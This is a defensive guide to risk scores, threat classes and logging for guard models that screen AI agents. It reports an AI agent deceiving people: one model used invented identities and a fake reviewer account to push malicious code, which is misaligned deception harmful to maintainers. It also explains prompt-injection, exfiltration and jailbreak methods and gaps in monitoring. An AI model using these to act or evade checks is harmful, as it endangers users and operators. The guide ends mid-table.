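# How to define and calibrate risk scores and threat classes for attacks on AI agents

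## What a threat verdict contains and where it is issued

An AI agent is a language model that reads data and takes actions through tools such as email, search or payments. Companies that run agents often add a guard model, which is a small classifier or a prompted language model that screens the agent's inputs and outputs. The guard model issues a verdict on each one. A full verdict has a risk score between 0 and 1, a recommendation (allow, review or block) and a threat class, which names the kind of attack. Operators use verdicts to stop attacks as they happen and to reconstruct them afterwards.

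Suppose an office agent can read a company's mailbox, look up its customers and send email, and an employee asks it to summarise the morning's messages. One message, from a supplier, is mostly about delivery dates, but near the end it includes an instruction to send the customer list to an outside address. If the agent complies, whoever wrote the instruction has stolen the list without breaking into the company's systems. Security researchers call this prompt injection, which means using text to try to replace the instructions of someone with more authority over the model. It is direct if the user types the text and indirect if, as here, the text arrives in data the agent reads.

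### Why the agent may obey the email

Databases once had a similar problem, when attackers typed commands into web forms and the database ran them. Parameterised queries fixed this because the database engine never interprets a value supplied that way as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C warns developers not to expect the same fix for language models. A model predicts the next token from all the text so far, and the employee's request and the supplier's paragraph are both part of that text. He suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component that an outsider can talk into misusing its privileges.

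*LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) traces the confusion to agent software joining every source into one stream of text. Tools make the confusion more serious, because an agent can turn a mistake into a wrong action, where a chatbot would only produce a wrong sentence.

Developers label the sources with tags that mark text as coming from the user, a tool or the model's own reasoning. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether those tags survive inside the model. They trained probes (simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations) on identical passages wrapped in different tags, so that the probes could learn only the effect of the tags. When they then wrapped a whole conversation in user tags, the probes still scored the passages written in the style of the model's reasoning at 85% on average for reasoning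 and only 2% for user text. That was one conversation on one open model, but they also found that style outweighed tags in other models. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probes measured the least confusion to 70% where they measured the most.

Labels still help somewhat. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes delimiters, role labels and warnings as useful engineering practice but not a hard security boundary. A separate guard model adds another imperfect layer of defense. If it is also a language model, the same attacks can work on it, so its measured error rates matter more than its design.

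### Where a guard model can look

Microsoft supports four screening points for agents in Foundry, its platform for building them. In the supplier case they come in this order:

- The **user prompt** is the employee's request for a summary. It is harmless, and a guard that checks only prompts will find nothing.
- The **tool output** is the email as the mailbox tool returns it. The malicious paragraph first appears here.
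- The **proposed action** is the agent's call to the email tool, with the customer list attached and an outside address as recipient.
- The **response** is the summary that the employee finally reads.

People disagree about which point matters most. *LivePI* (2026), a benchmark of indirect injection, includes a defence that screens text before the model reads it. It argues that checking only tool calls is too late, because the text has already influenced the model by then. *ActGuard* (2026) instead audits each action, including its arguments, just before it runs. Tool outputs often mix legitimate guidance with malicious instructions, so crude filtering discards information the task needs, such as the delivery dates here. The audit covers arguments because an attacker can leave a reasonable tool in place and change only the address.

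The address is the problem in the supplier case. Office agents normally send email, so a list of permitted tools would allow the call. Microsoft uses a very similar case to explain its Agent Control Specification, an open format for rules on agents. In its example, a rule checks the recipient of each outgoing email and blocks messages to external addresses before the call runs. The rule needs no classifier or score, but it would stop the agent from answering the supplier, so most companies will also want a more selective control.

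*AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) argues for a single check just before the final reply, because checking every tool call slows the agent down and a check at the end can examine the whole run. This is reasonable when the harm is in the reply itself, but the customer list would already have left the company by the time the check ran.

On the evidence so far, checks at several points complement each other. *MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues, 2026) combined checks for injection in user prompts, injection in tool results and sensitive actions that the user had not asked for. With one agent model, these cut the rate of successful attacks across six benchmarks from 27.1% to 7.8%. Adding checks for content that an agent's written role does not allow lowered the rate to 5.1%. In one run, a request grew from a quiz for one student into access to every student's records, and the first group of checks passed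 it but the role check blocked it.

All of this assumes that the action passes through a screening point. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) lists 15 paths by which an agent's actions can take effect. A gateway in front of the tool servers checks only the calls that the operator routes through it, so a script that opens its own network connection can bypass it. Monitoring in the operating system's kernel covers nearly every path but records no content, so a guard model has little to judge. Configuration can open gaps too. In Foundry, an agent's own guardrail fully overrides that of the underlying model, so if the agent's guardrail has no control for tool calls, nothing scans them. The absence of alarms in a log may therefore mean only that the actions were not checked.

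### The verdict as a record

Suppose the guard model screens the supplier's email as tool output. The logged verdict could look like this (the values are invented):

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Risk score | 0.93 |
| Recommendation | block |
| Threat class | prompt injection (indirect) |
| Item screened | message 4471, with a hash of its text |
| Screening point | tool output |
| Source | external email, supplier's address |
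| Evidence span | characters 1,412 to 1,655 |
| Guard model version | 2.3 |
| Scheme version | classes 1.4, thresholds 1.1 |

The score expresses how likely the item is to be an attack. The recommendation also depends on the consequences of a mistake, which differ between companies. For example, a score of 0.93 is more alarming when the agent can send email than when it can only read it. Logging both fields, instead of only a recommendation such as "block", lets an operator change a threshold and work out which recommendations last month's traffic would have received under the new one.

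The class identifies the kind of threat for the security team. An injected paragraph and an infected attachment may both score 0.93 but need different people to review them. A class cannot replace the decision to allow or block an item. In the Pydantic agent framework, a guard function should return true to allow, false to block, or a dedicated result object. The framework currently converts any other value to true or false by Python's usual rules, which treat any non-empty text as true, so a classifier that returns the label "unsafe" lets the item through.

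The verdict includes the source because the same words can be a legitimate instruction or an attack, depending on where they come from. If the employee had typed the sentence about the customer list, it might have been a legitimate request or a disciplinary matter. Microsoft's Prompt Shields make this distinction by treating attacks in the user's prompt separately from instructions hidden in documents, emails and web pages.

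The evidence span lets a reviewer go straight to the suspicious paragraph and lets software remove it while keeping the delivery dates. Character positions are only meaningful for the exact text they refer to, so the verdict also includes a hash, a short fingerprint that shows whether a stored copy of the email is the one the guard model screened. Logging the position and hash instead of the text also keeps the email's contents out of the log.

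If verdicts of "exfiltration" double in March, the cause may be a new wave of attacks, a retrained guard model or a change to the class definition. Analysts can tell these apart only by checking the version fields in the verdicts.

Logging formats already in use contain much of this. Microsoft's *Interface GuardrailDetails* has fields for the target, the decision and its reason, the versions of guard and policy, and a hash of the input. A companion format, Microsoft's *Interface GuardrailFinding*, requires a risk category and a severity for each finding. It also has an optional numeric score, described as a "risk/confidence score" without specifying which of the two it is. Google Cloud's *View Model Armor trace spans* lists the decision, the reason, the policy and the filters that the content violated, but no numeric score. Cisco also logs whether its guardrail was in "observe" or "action"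 mode. Any system that can run in both modes needs such a field, because a guard that is only observing does not enforce its recommendation to block.

The decisions also vary. AWS reports only whether its guardrail intervened. In Kachuee and colleagues' system, each check returns yes or no with a rationale, and a policy maps a violation to one of four outcomes: allow, reflect (the agent gets feedback and continues), confirm (the user must approve) or block. "Review" in the record above means the run pauses until a person decides. OpenAI calls this step human approval for sensitive actions and keeps it separate from its automatic guardrails.

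### What guard models return in practice

Few guard models output every field of the record. Mozilla.ai's software library any-guardrail gives many guard models a common interface, and its *Taxonomy* page sorts their outputs into six forms.

| Form | What the guard model returns | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | flagged or not flagged | a prompt-injection classifier |
| Multi-label | a separate score or verdict for each category | a safety classifier covering 12 kinds of harm |
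| Categorical | a verdict in terms of a fixed list of categories | Llama Guard's hazard codes |
| Score | one number for risk | a classifier that outputs a probability |
| Rubric | a grade, such as 1 to 5, against written criteria | a language model acting as judge |
| Span | the positions of the suspicious characters | a detector of personal data |

One guard model can combine several forms of output. In Mozilla.ai's catalogue, *Guardrails*, eight of the eleven entries under prompt injection are binary classifiers. For the supplier's email, a binary output alone would amount to "flagged". The library's common result format, set out in *Types*, has no dedicated fields for the source or the scheme version, so the software around the guard model would have to add them. The taxonomy also has stages for input, output and retrieved documents but none for a proposed action, so the operator must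 log that stage too.

A guard model that outputs neither a score nor a rubric leaves the score field empty, and the field should stay empty. *WildGuard*, a page in the library, describes a model from the Allen Institute for AI that answers yes or no to three questions: whether a request is harmful, whether the response is harmful and whether the response is a refusal. Recording each yes as 1.0 would make it look like a measured certainty. The library also rejects an item when it cannot parse WildGuard's verdict, and it marks the failure so that readers of the log can tell a broken guard model from a real attack.

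### Counting right and wrong verdicts

Testers judge a guard model by comparing its verdicts with which inputs actually contain attacks. Suppose it screens 1,000 emails, 20 of which contain attacks, and flags every email that scores above a cut-off, or threshold, of 0.5.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Harmless | 49 | 931 | 980 |

Recall is the share of attacks that the guard model flags, here 16 of 20, or 80%. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless items that it flags, here 49 of 980, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are attacks, here 16 of 65, or about 25%. Because attacks are rare, about three in four flags can be false alarms even when recall is fairly high and the FPR is low.

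Raising the threshold produces fewer false alarms but more missed attacks. If the guard model flags 12 attacks and 10 harmless emails at a threshold of 0.8, precision rises to 55% and recall falls to 60%.

These rates also depend on the test set, so an FPR quoted without its test set gives little information. Mozilla.ai measured WildGuard's FPR at 1.2% on XSTest and 79% on OR-Bench, although both test for false alarms on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

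Calibration is a separate property. Scores are calibrated if they match how often attacks occur, so that about 80% of items scored 0.8 are attacks. Halving calibrated scores along with the threshold would leave the table above unchanged, but the scores would no longer match the attack rate. Guard models can be badly calibrated. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) reports that PIGuard, a prompt-injection classifier, gave a score of 1.00 to a tool's harmless message confirming a password update. On a calibrated scale, every item with that score would be an attack.

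### The five threat classes

The record needs a fixed list of classes, and five cover the attacks discussed here. Prompt injection is text meant to replace the instructions of someone with more authority over the model. A jailbreak is an attempt to make a model break its own safety rules. Exfiltration is moving data to someone not entitled to it. Malware is software written to harm its victim or act against the victim's interests. Social engineering is deceiving or pressuring a person, or an agent acting for one, into a harmful act.

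The definitions overlap, and vendors divide the classes differently. For example, any-guardrail puts prompt injection and jailbreaks in a single category. The supplier's email fits two classes because its method is prompt injection and its goal is exfiltration. A guard model that screened the email and then the agent's attempt to send the list could reasonably log a different class for each.

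## Defining the five threat classes and the boundaries between them

The supplier's email fits two classes because the five names describe different aspects of an attack. Prompt injection refers to how the attacker gains control of the model, and jailbreak refers to which rules the attacker wants the model to break. Exfiltration is a goal. Malware is software that someone either asks the model to write or delivers to the agent. Social engineering is a way of persuading the victim.

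Some attacks fit more than two classes. In July 2026, Ayush Paul found a way to make Anthropic's assistant, Claude, reveal facts about its user, as the developer Simon Willison reports on his blog in *162 posts tagged "prompt-injection"*. Paul's website contained instructions that the user had never given, which is prompt injection. Paul used the pretext that Claude had to identify its user to get past an anti-abuse check, which is social engineering. Paul then received the user's name, home city and employer, which is exfiltration.

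The classes become usable once each has its own test, which an item passes or fails regardless of its results on the other four. The table restates each definition as a question and gives the answer that puts an item in the class.

| Class | Deciding question | Answer that puts an item in the class |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Whose authority does it override? | that of someone who ranks above the item's author |
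| Jailbreak | Whose rules would the model break? | its own, because of something designed to defeat them |
| Exfiltration | Where would the data go? | to an unentitled recipient, on purpose and not by accident |
| Malware | What does the software do? | deliberate harm, whether the item requests the software or contains it |
| Social engineering | Whom does the attacker deceive or pressure? | a person, or an agent that makes decisions on a person's behalf |

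### Is a jailbreak a kind of prompt injection?

Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, distinguishes it from jailbreaking. In a March 2024 post, included in his *Prompt injection* (2025), he defines prompt injection as an attack on an application that joins untrusted input to a trusted prompt written by its developer. If nothing joins the two, there is no injection. He defines a jailbreak as an attack on the safety filters built into the model itself. A user who talks to a bare model can jailbreak it but has no developer's prompt to inject anything into.

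He gives two practical reasons for keeping the terms apart. The first is that the potential harm differs. In 2024 he thought the most common harm from a jailbreak was an embarrassing screenshot and the worst was help with a crime, whereas the harm from an injection depends on what the application can do, and can be serious if an assistant has access to a mailbox. The second is that a vendor may train a detector on jailbreaks and sell it as protection against injection. That detector might catch a disguised request for a napalm recipe but miss a plain sentence asking the assistant to forward the latest sales figures, since the sentence contains nothing forbidden and is an attack only because of who wrote it.

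The ranking of stakes is now dated. In August 2026 Willison described researchers who took encrypted records of reasoning from frontier models, replayed them into weaker models from the same companies, and jailbroke the weaker models to read them. The jailbreak let the researchers steal information that the companies had deliberately hidden. The argument about detectors still holds, and it matters more than the ranking to anyone choosing a guard model.

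Others have reached the same view. In *Prompt Injection VS Jailbreaking*, Schulhoff (2024) says he had always treated jailbreaks as a subset of injection until a conversation on X changed his mind. In *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trace injection to the lack of privilege isolation between inputs with different levels of trust, and exclude papers about jailbreaks from their review.

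OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on application security, takes the opposite view and treats jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. Its *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* defines the vulnerability by its effect, which is that prompts alter the model's behaviour or output in unintended ways. An attack that makes a model drop its safety rules has that effect. The definition does not require a malicious author. In one of OWASP's scenarios, a company hides an instruction in a job description to identify applications written by AI, and an applicant unaware of the instruction triggers it by using a language model to improve a CV.

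The best argument for OWASP's grouping is that jailbreaks and injections often work in the same way. Ye and colleagues, whose probes showed that style can outweigh role tags, also used style to get forbidden answers. According to Willison's summary, their forbidden requests included a passage that imitated the model's private reasoning and cited an invented policy allowing the answer. When Ye and colleagues rewrote such passages in a different style, the average success rate fell from 61% to 10%. The goal was a jailbreak, but the attack succeeded because the model treated the user's text as if it had more authority than it did, which is also why injection works.

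OWASP (2026) published a new edition of its list on 3 August. According to Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026), a guide from a testing-software vendor, the entry for prompt injection now covers any input that alters the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend, including images, audio, tool output and stored memory. Jailbreaks would fit that wording too. The new edition also renumbered entries, changing LLM06 from "excessive agency" in 2025 to "unbounded consumption" in 2026, so a verdict that includes an OWASP number also needs the year.

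Two other reference works differ on whether to classify jailbreaking as prompt injection. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) placed it under direct prompt injection in the January 2024 edition of its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST AI 100-2. Willison, in *51 items tagged "promptinjection"*, called that a misclassification. MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems, has separate identifiers for the two, which OWASP lists as AML.T0051 for prompt injection, with direct and indirect variants, and AML.T0054 for jailbreaks.

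A single entry for injection and jailbreaks suits a list of risks for developers, who have to deal with both, but it works less well in a verdict because different people can fix the two problems. OWASP notes that developers can reduce injection through system prompts (the standing instructions that an application gives its model) and input handling, while preventing jailbreaks requires continual updates to the model's training and safety mechanisms. A company that runs an agent can delete a paragraph from an email or take away a tool, but it usually cannot retrain the model. Separate classes also let analysts add the two counts when they need to report in OWASP's terms, whereas they could not split a merged count without relabelling every item.

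### Whose authority and whose rules

For most agents, the model's developer has the most authority, followed by the operator, who deploys the agent and writes its system prompt, and then the user. Emails, web pages and tool outputs have no authority of their own. If a customer tries to persuade a shop's assistant to exceed the operator's refund limit, that is direct prompt injection. If the same customer tries to trick it into explaining how to make a nerve agent, that is a jailbreak, because the rule against doing so comes from the developer and applies in every shop.

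The boundary is less clear when the operator also writes safety rules. Willison acknowledges that many chat products put safety features in the system prompt, where an injection can defeat them, and cites ChatGPT's restrictions on image generation as an example. He also observes that Llama 2 strongly resists harmful prompts even without a system prompt.

To tell a jailbreak from an injection, a team can remove the system prompt and make the forbidden request plainly. If the model still refuses, the rule is the model's own, and an attempt to get around it is a jailbreak. If the model complies, the rule was the operator's, and the attempt is an injection. A label can change when the operator switches to another model, so teams that want stable labels can list the rules they treat as the model's own.

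A forbidden request becomes a jailbreak only when the user adds something to defeat the refusal, such as a persona without rules, a fictional frame or an encoding that disguises the topic. *LLMs Caught in the Crossfire* (Li, Gao et al., 2025) uses the word more loosely, to mean inducing a model to output harmful content. On that definition, a plain forbidden request counts as a jailbreak whenever the model answers it. A guard model that screens prompts before the model responds could not apply this definition, because it depends on the response.

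Instructions in outside data need similar care, because agents often have good reason to follow them. A developer who asks a coding agent to run a project's tests expects it to read the project's notes on how to do that. Wang and colleagues call such jobs context-dependent tasks and found that benchmarks largely overlook them. Many defences score well by suppressing whatever the agent reads during a task, then fail on realistic work that depends on it. When a document contains an instruction, what matters is whether the user's request already covers it. A request to run the tests covers running the test command in the notes, but not uploading the developer's passwords, even if the notes list that as a step in the tests.

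Some overrides happen without an attacker. The documentation for one of Willison's software tools included a sample prompt that asked a model to play a witty gerbil. When someone built a chatbot on that documentation and asked it about the meaning of life, the search step retrieved the sample and the chatbot answered as a gerbil. Willison calls this accidental indirect prompt injection, and OWASP also recognises unintentional injection. Since a threat class should name an attack, it is better to leave the class empty in such cases and note that the agent obeyed text it should only have read. A guard model cannot observe intent directly, so it has to rely on signs such as hidden text, wording aimed at AI systems or a request unrelated to the user's task.

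### Where the data goes

Exfiltration has two common meanings. *Security Assessment and Mitigation Strategies for Large Language Models* (Onitiju and Vakilinia, 2026) sorts jailbreak prompts into six categories and uses "data exfiltration" for those that try to make a model repeat sensitive training data or reveal proprietary information. People who run agents usually mean data leaving through a tool, such as a customer list sent through the email tool. Putting both under one label makes the training data worse, because a classifier then has to learn two patterns with little in common.

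Extracting data from the model and leaking it through a tool both satisfy the test if the recipient is not entitled to the data. Evidence of extraction appears in the model's response, while evidence of a tool leak appears in a proposed action. A subtype in the verdict is enough to distinguish them.

The operator has to decide who is entitled to what. For example, users often try to make an assistant reveal its system prompt. OWASP's 2026 list has a separate entry for exposure of this kind of hidden context, and according to Respan, OWASP has long advised never treating the system prompt as a secret. An operator who follows that advice has no reason to label these attempts as exfiltration, but an operator who has put a customer's contract terms in the prompt does.

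Asking who receives the data also helps with unusual channels. Respan lists tool arguments, reasoning traces, logs and even response timing among the channels the 2026 edition covers. Paul's attack on Claude leaked data through the links Claude chose to follow. Anthropic had restricted Claude's web tool to addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned, which stopped an attacker from having Claude write private data into an address. But the tool could also follow links on pages it had already opened. Paul built a site with nested links for the letters of the alphabet, and Claude spelled out the answers by following them. Each request revealed only one more letter, so a guard model that judged requests one at a time would have had little evidence of an attack. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following those links.

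Exfiltration does not require the agent to send the data itself. In 2023, Willison described a variant in which injected instructions make the assistant encode private data, display it as an error code, and ask the user to paste the code into a website to recover lost files. A guard model that watches only tool calls would not detect the transfer. This attack is exfiltration because the data reaches the attacker, and also social engineering because the attacker deceives the user.

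An operator who counted only exfiltration would miss most of the injection attacks that researchers have studied. Wang and colleagues recorded the route and the goal separately for 37 papers on injection attacks. Twenty used the indirect route. Four aimed at confidentiality and 30 at integrity, which mostly meant changing what the system did.

### What the software does

A guard model can encounter malware as a request for malicious code or as a delivery of it. To study requests, Li and colleagues wrote 320 by hand, covering 29 kinds of function, and rewrote each one with 11 jailbreak methods to produce the 3,520 prompts of a benchmark called MalwareBench. The 29 models they tested refused an average of 60.93% of the original requests and 39.92% of the rewritten ones. Those models all date from early 2025 or before, so the rates are out of date, but the design still illustrates the boundary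 between malware and jailbreak well. The original requests belong under malware alone, and the rewritten ones belong under both. A detector trained only on the rewritten requests could learn to detect the jailbreaks and miss a plain request for malware.

Responses need to be judged separately. Li and colleagues graded answers on a scale from 1, for irrelevant text, to 4, for a detailed description with well-developed code. A level 2 answer gives the basic idea without any code, so it is not malware, although the operator may still want to block it. Some of the models produced code that looked normal but contained hidden malicious logic, so a label has to depend on what the code does.

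A program's function does not always show whether it is malware, because technicians repair laptops with remote-control software that a criminal could use to spy on their owners. The two uses differ in whether the person affected has agreed. Concealment is strong evidence that they have not, so a request for a monitoring program that hides from the computer's user should count as malware. Code in which a coding assistant left a security hole by mistake should not count as malware, because nobody wrote it to do harm. Respan reports that OWASP's 2026 edition covers such code under "improper output handling".

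An attacker can deliver malware to an agent with or without prompt injection. In 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger put an instruction on a web page to download and run a file, and a version of Claude that could operate a computer was vulnerable to it, as Willison notes in *163 posts tagged "prompt-injection"*. That attack was both prompt injection and malware. In August 2026 Rehberger attacked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in another way. When the agent unpacked an archive and ran some code, a file from the archive ran in place of a standard software library. Rehberger says this works 80% of the time.

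One reader pointed out that the agent had never followed a malicious instruction. Willison agreed and called it a "confused environment attack". Under the tests here, it is malware, not injection, and a guard model that searches text for instructions would find none in the archive. Such labels also have consequences during an attack. In a few of Rehberger's runs, Claude noticed the malware and tried to stop it. The agent's automatic screening had let the malware start, but it blocked the command to shut it down.

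The opposite problem is text that behaves like malware. Willison reports that Håkon Måløy showed how hidden instructions in a document could make Microsoft's Copilot for Word copy them into the next document it helped write, from which they could spread further. This is a worm except that it contains no code for a computer to run. It is more useful to classify it as prompt injection, because a scanner that looks for malicious programs will not find it and the fix is to change how Copilot treats the text it reads. Someone could reasonably classify it as malware instead, but the choice has to be in the written definition, or reviewers will each make their own.

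### Whom the attacker deceives

Social engineering can target the model, the agent's user or a third party. Onitiju and Vakilinia use the term for prompts that work on the model through flattery, false urgency or appeals to authority. If a scheme has a jailbreak class, most of those prompts belong in it. Someone who flatters a model into writing a drug recipe is getting it to break a rule, not deceiving a person into acting against their own interests.

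An agent can be the target of social engineering when it makes decisions for somebody. Suppose an office agent pays invoices, and an email that seems to come from a supplier gives new bank details for a real debt. The agent does its job, but the money goes to a thief. This is social engineering because the email contains a lie about who owns an account, and the lie would have worked equally well on a clerk. The email doesn't replace any instruction or break any safety rule.

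OWASP's definition by effect would probably cover this email as an indirect injection, since outside content changed what the agent did in a way nobody intended. But the email contains no override for a detector to find, and a team that counted it as a missed injection would try to improve the wrong component. The remedy is to call the supplier on a known number, as accounts departments already do. If the email also claimed that this payment was exempt from the operator's approval rule, it would meet the test for injection as well.

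A definition of social engineering has to cover the text an agent sends, because the agent can also be the deceiver. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute was testing the hacking abilities of models with internet access and with the developers' safety filters switched off. In 122 attempts it found 19 instances of agents taking unsanctioned action on the live internet. In the most serious, according to Willison, Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code accepted into an open-source project. It emailed the maintainers under invented identities and used a second account to pose as an independent reviewer. The institute knows of no real harm. A guard model that screened only the agent's inputs would have missed the deception, which was in the agent's own messages.

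### Nine cases

The table applies the tests to nine invented or simplified cases. It lists every class that fits each case, even if a scheme later keeps only one.

| Case | Threat class | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker plants a jailbreak template on a web page for visiting agents to obey | prompt injection (indirect), jailbreak | The page has no authority, and the template targets the model's safety rules |
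| A user asks for a keylogger, a program that records typing, and wants it hidden from the computer's owner | malware (requested) | The program would spy on its victim, but nothing in the request tries to defeat a refusal |
| A user asks for the same keylogger and tells the model to play a character without rules | malware (requested), jailbreak | The persona is there to defeat the refusal |
| A customer tries to make a shop's assistant ignore the refund limit | prompt injection (direct) | The operator set the limit |
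| An email gives false bank details for a real invoice | social engineering | The agent follows its normal instructions and acts on a lie |
| An agent emails the payroll file to the wrong one of two colleagues with the same name | none | Nobody was trying to obtain the file |
| A downloaded archive contains a file that runs in place of a standard library | malware (delivered) | The agent follows no malicious instruction |
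| Instructions on a web page make an agent show its user an "error code" that contains private data, to be pasted into a website | prompt injection (indirect), exfiltration, social engineering | The page takes control, the data reaches an outsider, and the user believes a lie |
| A news article about prompt injection quotes an attack | none | The article reports an instruction and does not give one |

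The rival schemes differ most on the jailbreak template. Real Python, a site for programmers, uses planted content with jailbreak framing to show how the two categories overlap. OWASP would need only one label for it. With two labels, the operator knows to block the page and the model's developer learns that a template is in circulation. If the template had been in a researcher's collection, with nothing to suggest that the reading agent should use it, the right class would have been none.

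The payroll file is hard to classify because a guard model that screens the proposed action may have access only to a sensitive attachment and an unexpected recipient. "Exfiltration" is a reasonable first guess from that evidence. A reviewer who can read the whole run will find no attacker and should correct the class. Blocking the email was right either way, but if the correction isn't logged, the company will count its own mistakes as attacks and may spend money on the wrong defence.

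Articles about attacks are common. Willison's weblog quotes many attacks word for word, and any agent that researches the subject is likely to read pages like it. Flagging them is over-defence, meaning a false alarm on harmless text because it looks like an attack. But quoted text can still be dangerous. The gerbil chatbot obeyed a sample that was only there to illustrate a feature, and an attacker can present a live instruction as an example. The reviewer therefore has to read the text around the quotation. If the next paragraph invites AI systems to try the example on their user's files, the article is an attack.

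## Arranging the classes in a scheme and testing whether labels agree

The web page that makes an agent show its user a false error code fits three of the five classes, and the supplier's email fits two. A designer has to decide what a guard model should log for items that fit more than one class. This decision also affects detection, because a classifier that must choose one class can give an obvious attack a mediocre score in every class. Under any design, two people who label the same item need to agree often enough for the counts to be meaningful.

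### Four designs

Four common designs would record the supplier's email differently.

| Design | Record for the supplier's email |
|---|---|
| One label per item | prompt injection |
| Several independent labels | prompt injection: yes; exfiltration: yes; the other three: no |
| Hierarchy | prompt injection → indirect → instruction in an email |
| Separate axes | route: email; technique: plain instruction; goal: exfiltration |

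Giving each alert one label is practical because each alert goes to one team, the class counts add up to the number of alerts, and the output is easy to check. In *Autonomous OSS Threat Detection via Taxonomy-Aligned LLMs* (2026), GPT-4 sorted 999 incidents in open-source software supply chains into exactly one of five categories and returned only the label, which ruled out invalid or ambiguous answers. A single label works if the categories are real alternatives, but it loses information if they overlap. Onitiju and Vakilinia compute a separate score for each of six attack categories from eight features, such as urgency and obfuscation. Their system reports the category with the highest score, provided that it passes that category's own threshold, so a prompt that passes two thresholds still gets one label.

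Independent labels let an item carry every class that applies to it. *SoK* (2025), a survey of attacks and defences, labels methods this way because a single dominant label would hide combinations. Combinations are common. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, sorted 4,663 attack templates from thirteen benchmarks by how the attacker constructed the text, and only 38.3% fitted a single class. Their six classes differ from the five used here, so the percentage won't carry over, but any scheme that allows only one label will have the same problem. With independent labels, the guard model has to make five decisions per item, each with its own threshold and error rate.

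A hierarchy lets a labeller stop at the level that the evidence supports. An analyst can log "prompt injection" during an incident and add the technique a week later. Managers can count attacks by top-level class, while testers use the bottom level to check that they have covered every known variant. Damianakis and Psounis's hierarchy has six classes, 34 techniques and 131 sub-techniques. The weakness of a tree is that each category has only one parent, although many attacks could fit under two.

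Separate axes avoid that by splitting one large question into several small ones. Four routes, six techniques and four goals can describe 96 kinds of attack with only 14 labels, and two reviewers who disagree about the technique can still agree about the goal. Much of the confusion between existing schemes comes from mixing these questions. Damianakis and Psounis collected 1,488 categories from 44 earlier schemes and found that 709 of them described something other than how the attacker had built the text, such as the delivery or the goal. However, a guard model may be unable to fill in every field. It can often infer the goal from the email alone, but it may be unable to identify the route from a suspicious tool call.

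Whichever design a team picks, there is a good argument for few, coarse classes, because most security teams have only a handful of distinct responses. If two classes lead the same person to do the same thing, separating them adds labelling work without improving the response. Rare classes also have too few examples to train on or to measure an error rate with.

For the five classes here, independent labels are the safest basis, because the classes are based on different questions and one item can pass the tests for several. A team that needs one queue per alert can add a "primary class" field with a written order of precedence, but it should also keep the full set of labels. Otherwise, a rise in a high-ranking class will make the classes below it seem to shrink.

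### How a softmax splits an attack between two classes

A classifier that has to choose one class usually ends in a softmax, a function that turns raw scores into probabilities that add up to 1. If the raw scores are $z_1, \dots, z_K$, the probability of class $k$ is

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a three-class classifier gives the supplier's email equally high raw scores for injection and exfiltration. The last column shows independent outputs for the same raw scores. These outputs apply the sigmoid function, $1/(1+e^{-z})$, to each raw score $z$, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question.

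| Class | Raw score | Softmax | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 0 | 0.06 | not needed |
| Prompt injection | 2 | 0.47 | 0.88 |
| Exfiltration | 2 | 0.47 | 0.88 |

With a threshold of 0.5 for each class, the softmax classifier flags nothing, although it gives the email only a 6% chance of being harmless. Stronger evidence doesn't help, because if both raw scores rise to 10, each probability approaches 0.5 but doesn't pass it.

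A softmax classifier trained on single labels estimates how likely a labeller is to choose each label. If labellers choose injection for half of such emails and exfiltration for the other half, 0.47 for each is about right, but the injection score is not the probability that the email contains an injection.

Meta had this problem with Prompt Guard, a small classifier with three labels: benign, injection and jailbreak. Its model card, *Prompt-Guard-86M*, states that the two attack labels overlap because injected text often uses jailbreak techniques, and that the model labels such inputs as jailbreaks. The card's sample code for screening tool outputs and web pages applies a softmax and then adds the injection and jailbreak probabilities. In the example above, this sum is 0.94, which is a sensible basis for a risk score.

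Adding the probabilities corrects the score but leaves the class ambiguous. Two probabilities of 0.47 can mean that the item belongs to both classes, or that it belongs to one and the classifier can't tell which. An operator who needs to distinguish these cases needs a classifier with an independent output for each class, trained on data in which labellers could choose more than one class.

### A matrix of targets and techniques

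In *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) at the security company Palo Alto Networks tried separate axes on a large scale. They used a language model to extract attacks on models in use, leaving out attacks on training, from 932 papers published between 2023 and early 2026. The model found 6,366 mentions, which the team reduced to 2,521 distinct attacks by merging duplicates and variant names.

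The attack GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient) had 29 names across 376 papers. It automatically searches for a string of characters that makes a model comply with a forbidden request. If guard models logged attack names as free text, an analyst could count one technique as dozens, so a scheme needs fixed identifiers, each with a list of known aliases.

Iyer and colleagues sorted the attacks into a tree with 507 leaves, or lowest-level categories. The papers supplied attacks for 401 of them. The team added the other 106 from the security literature and its own reasoning about possible threats, including injection through a calendar invitation. They then placed each leaf in a matrix of four targets and six techniques.

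The targets come from STRIDE, a checklist that software engineers use to think through threats. Its letters stand for spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Iyer and colleagues decided that spoofing (pretending to be someone else) and repudiation (denying one's actions) do not apply to attacks on a running model, so they made a row for each of the other four. Each column corresponds to a defence that an attack gets past. For example, persuasion gets past safety training, and obfuscation gets past input filters. The numbers in the table refer to leaves, the most specific classes in the scheme.

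| Target (STRIDE threat) | Instructional | Persuasion | Obfuscation | Cross-modal | Indirect injection | Model internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and alignment bypass (tampering) | 78 | 108 | 125 | 53 | 0 | 13 |
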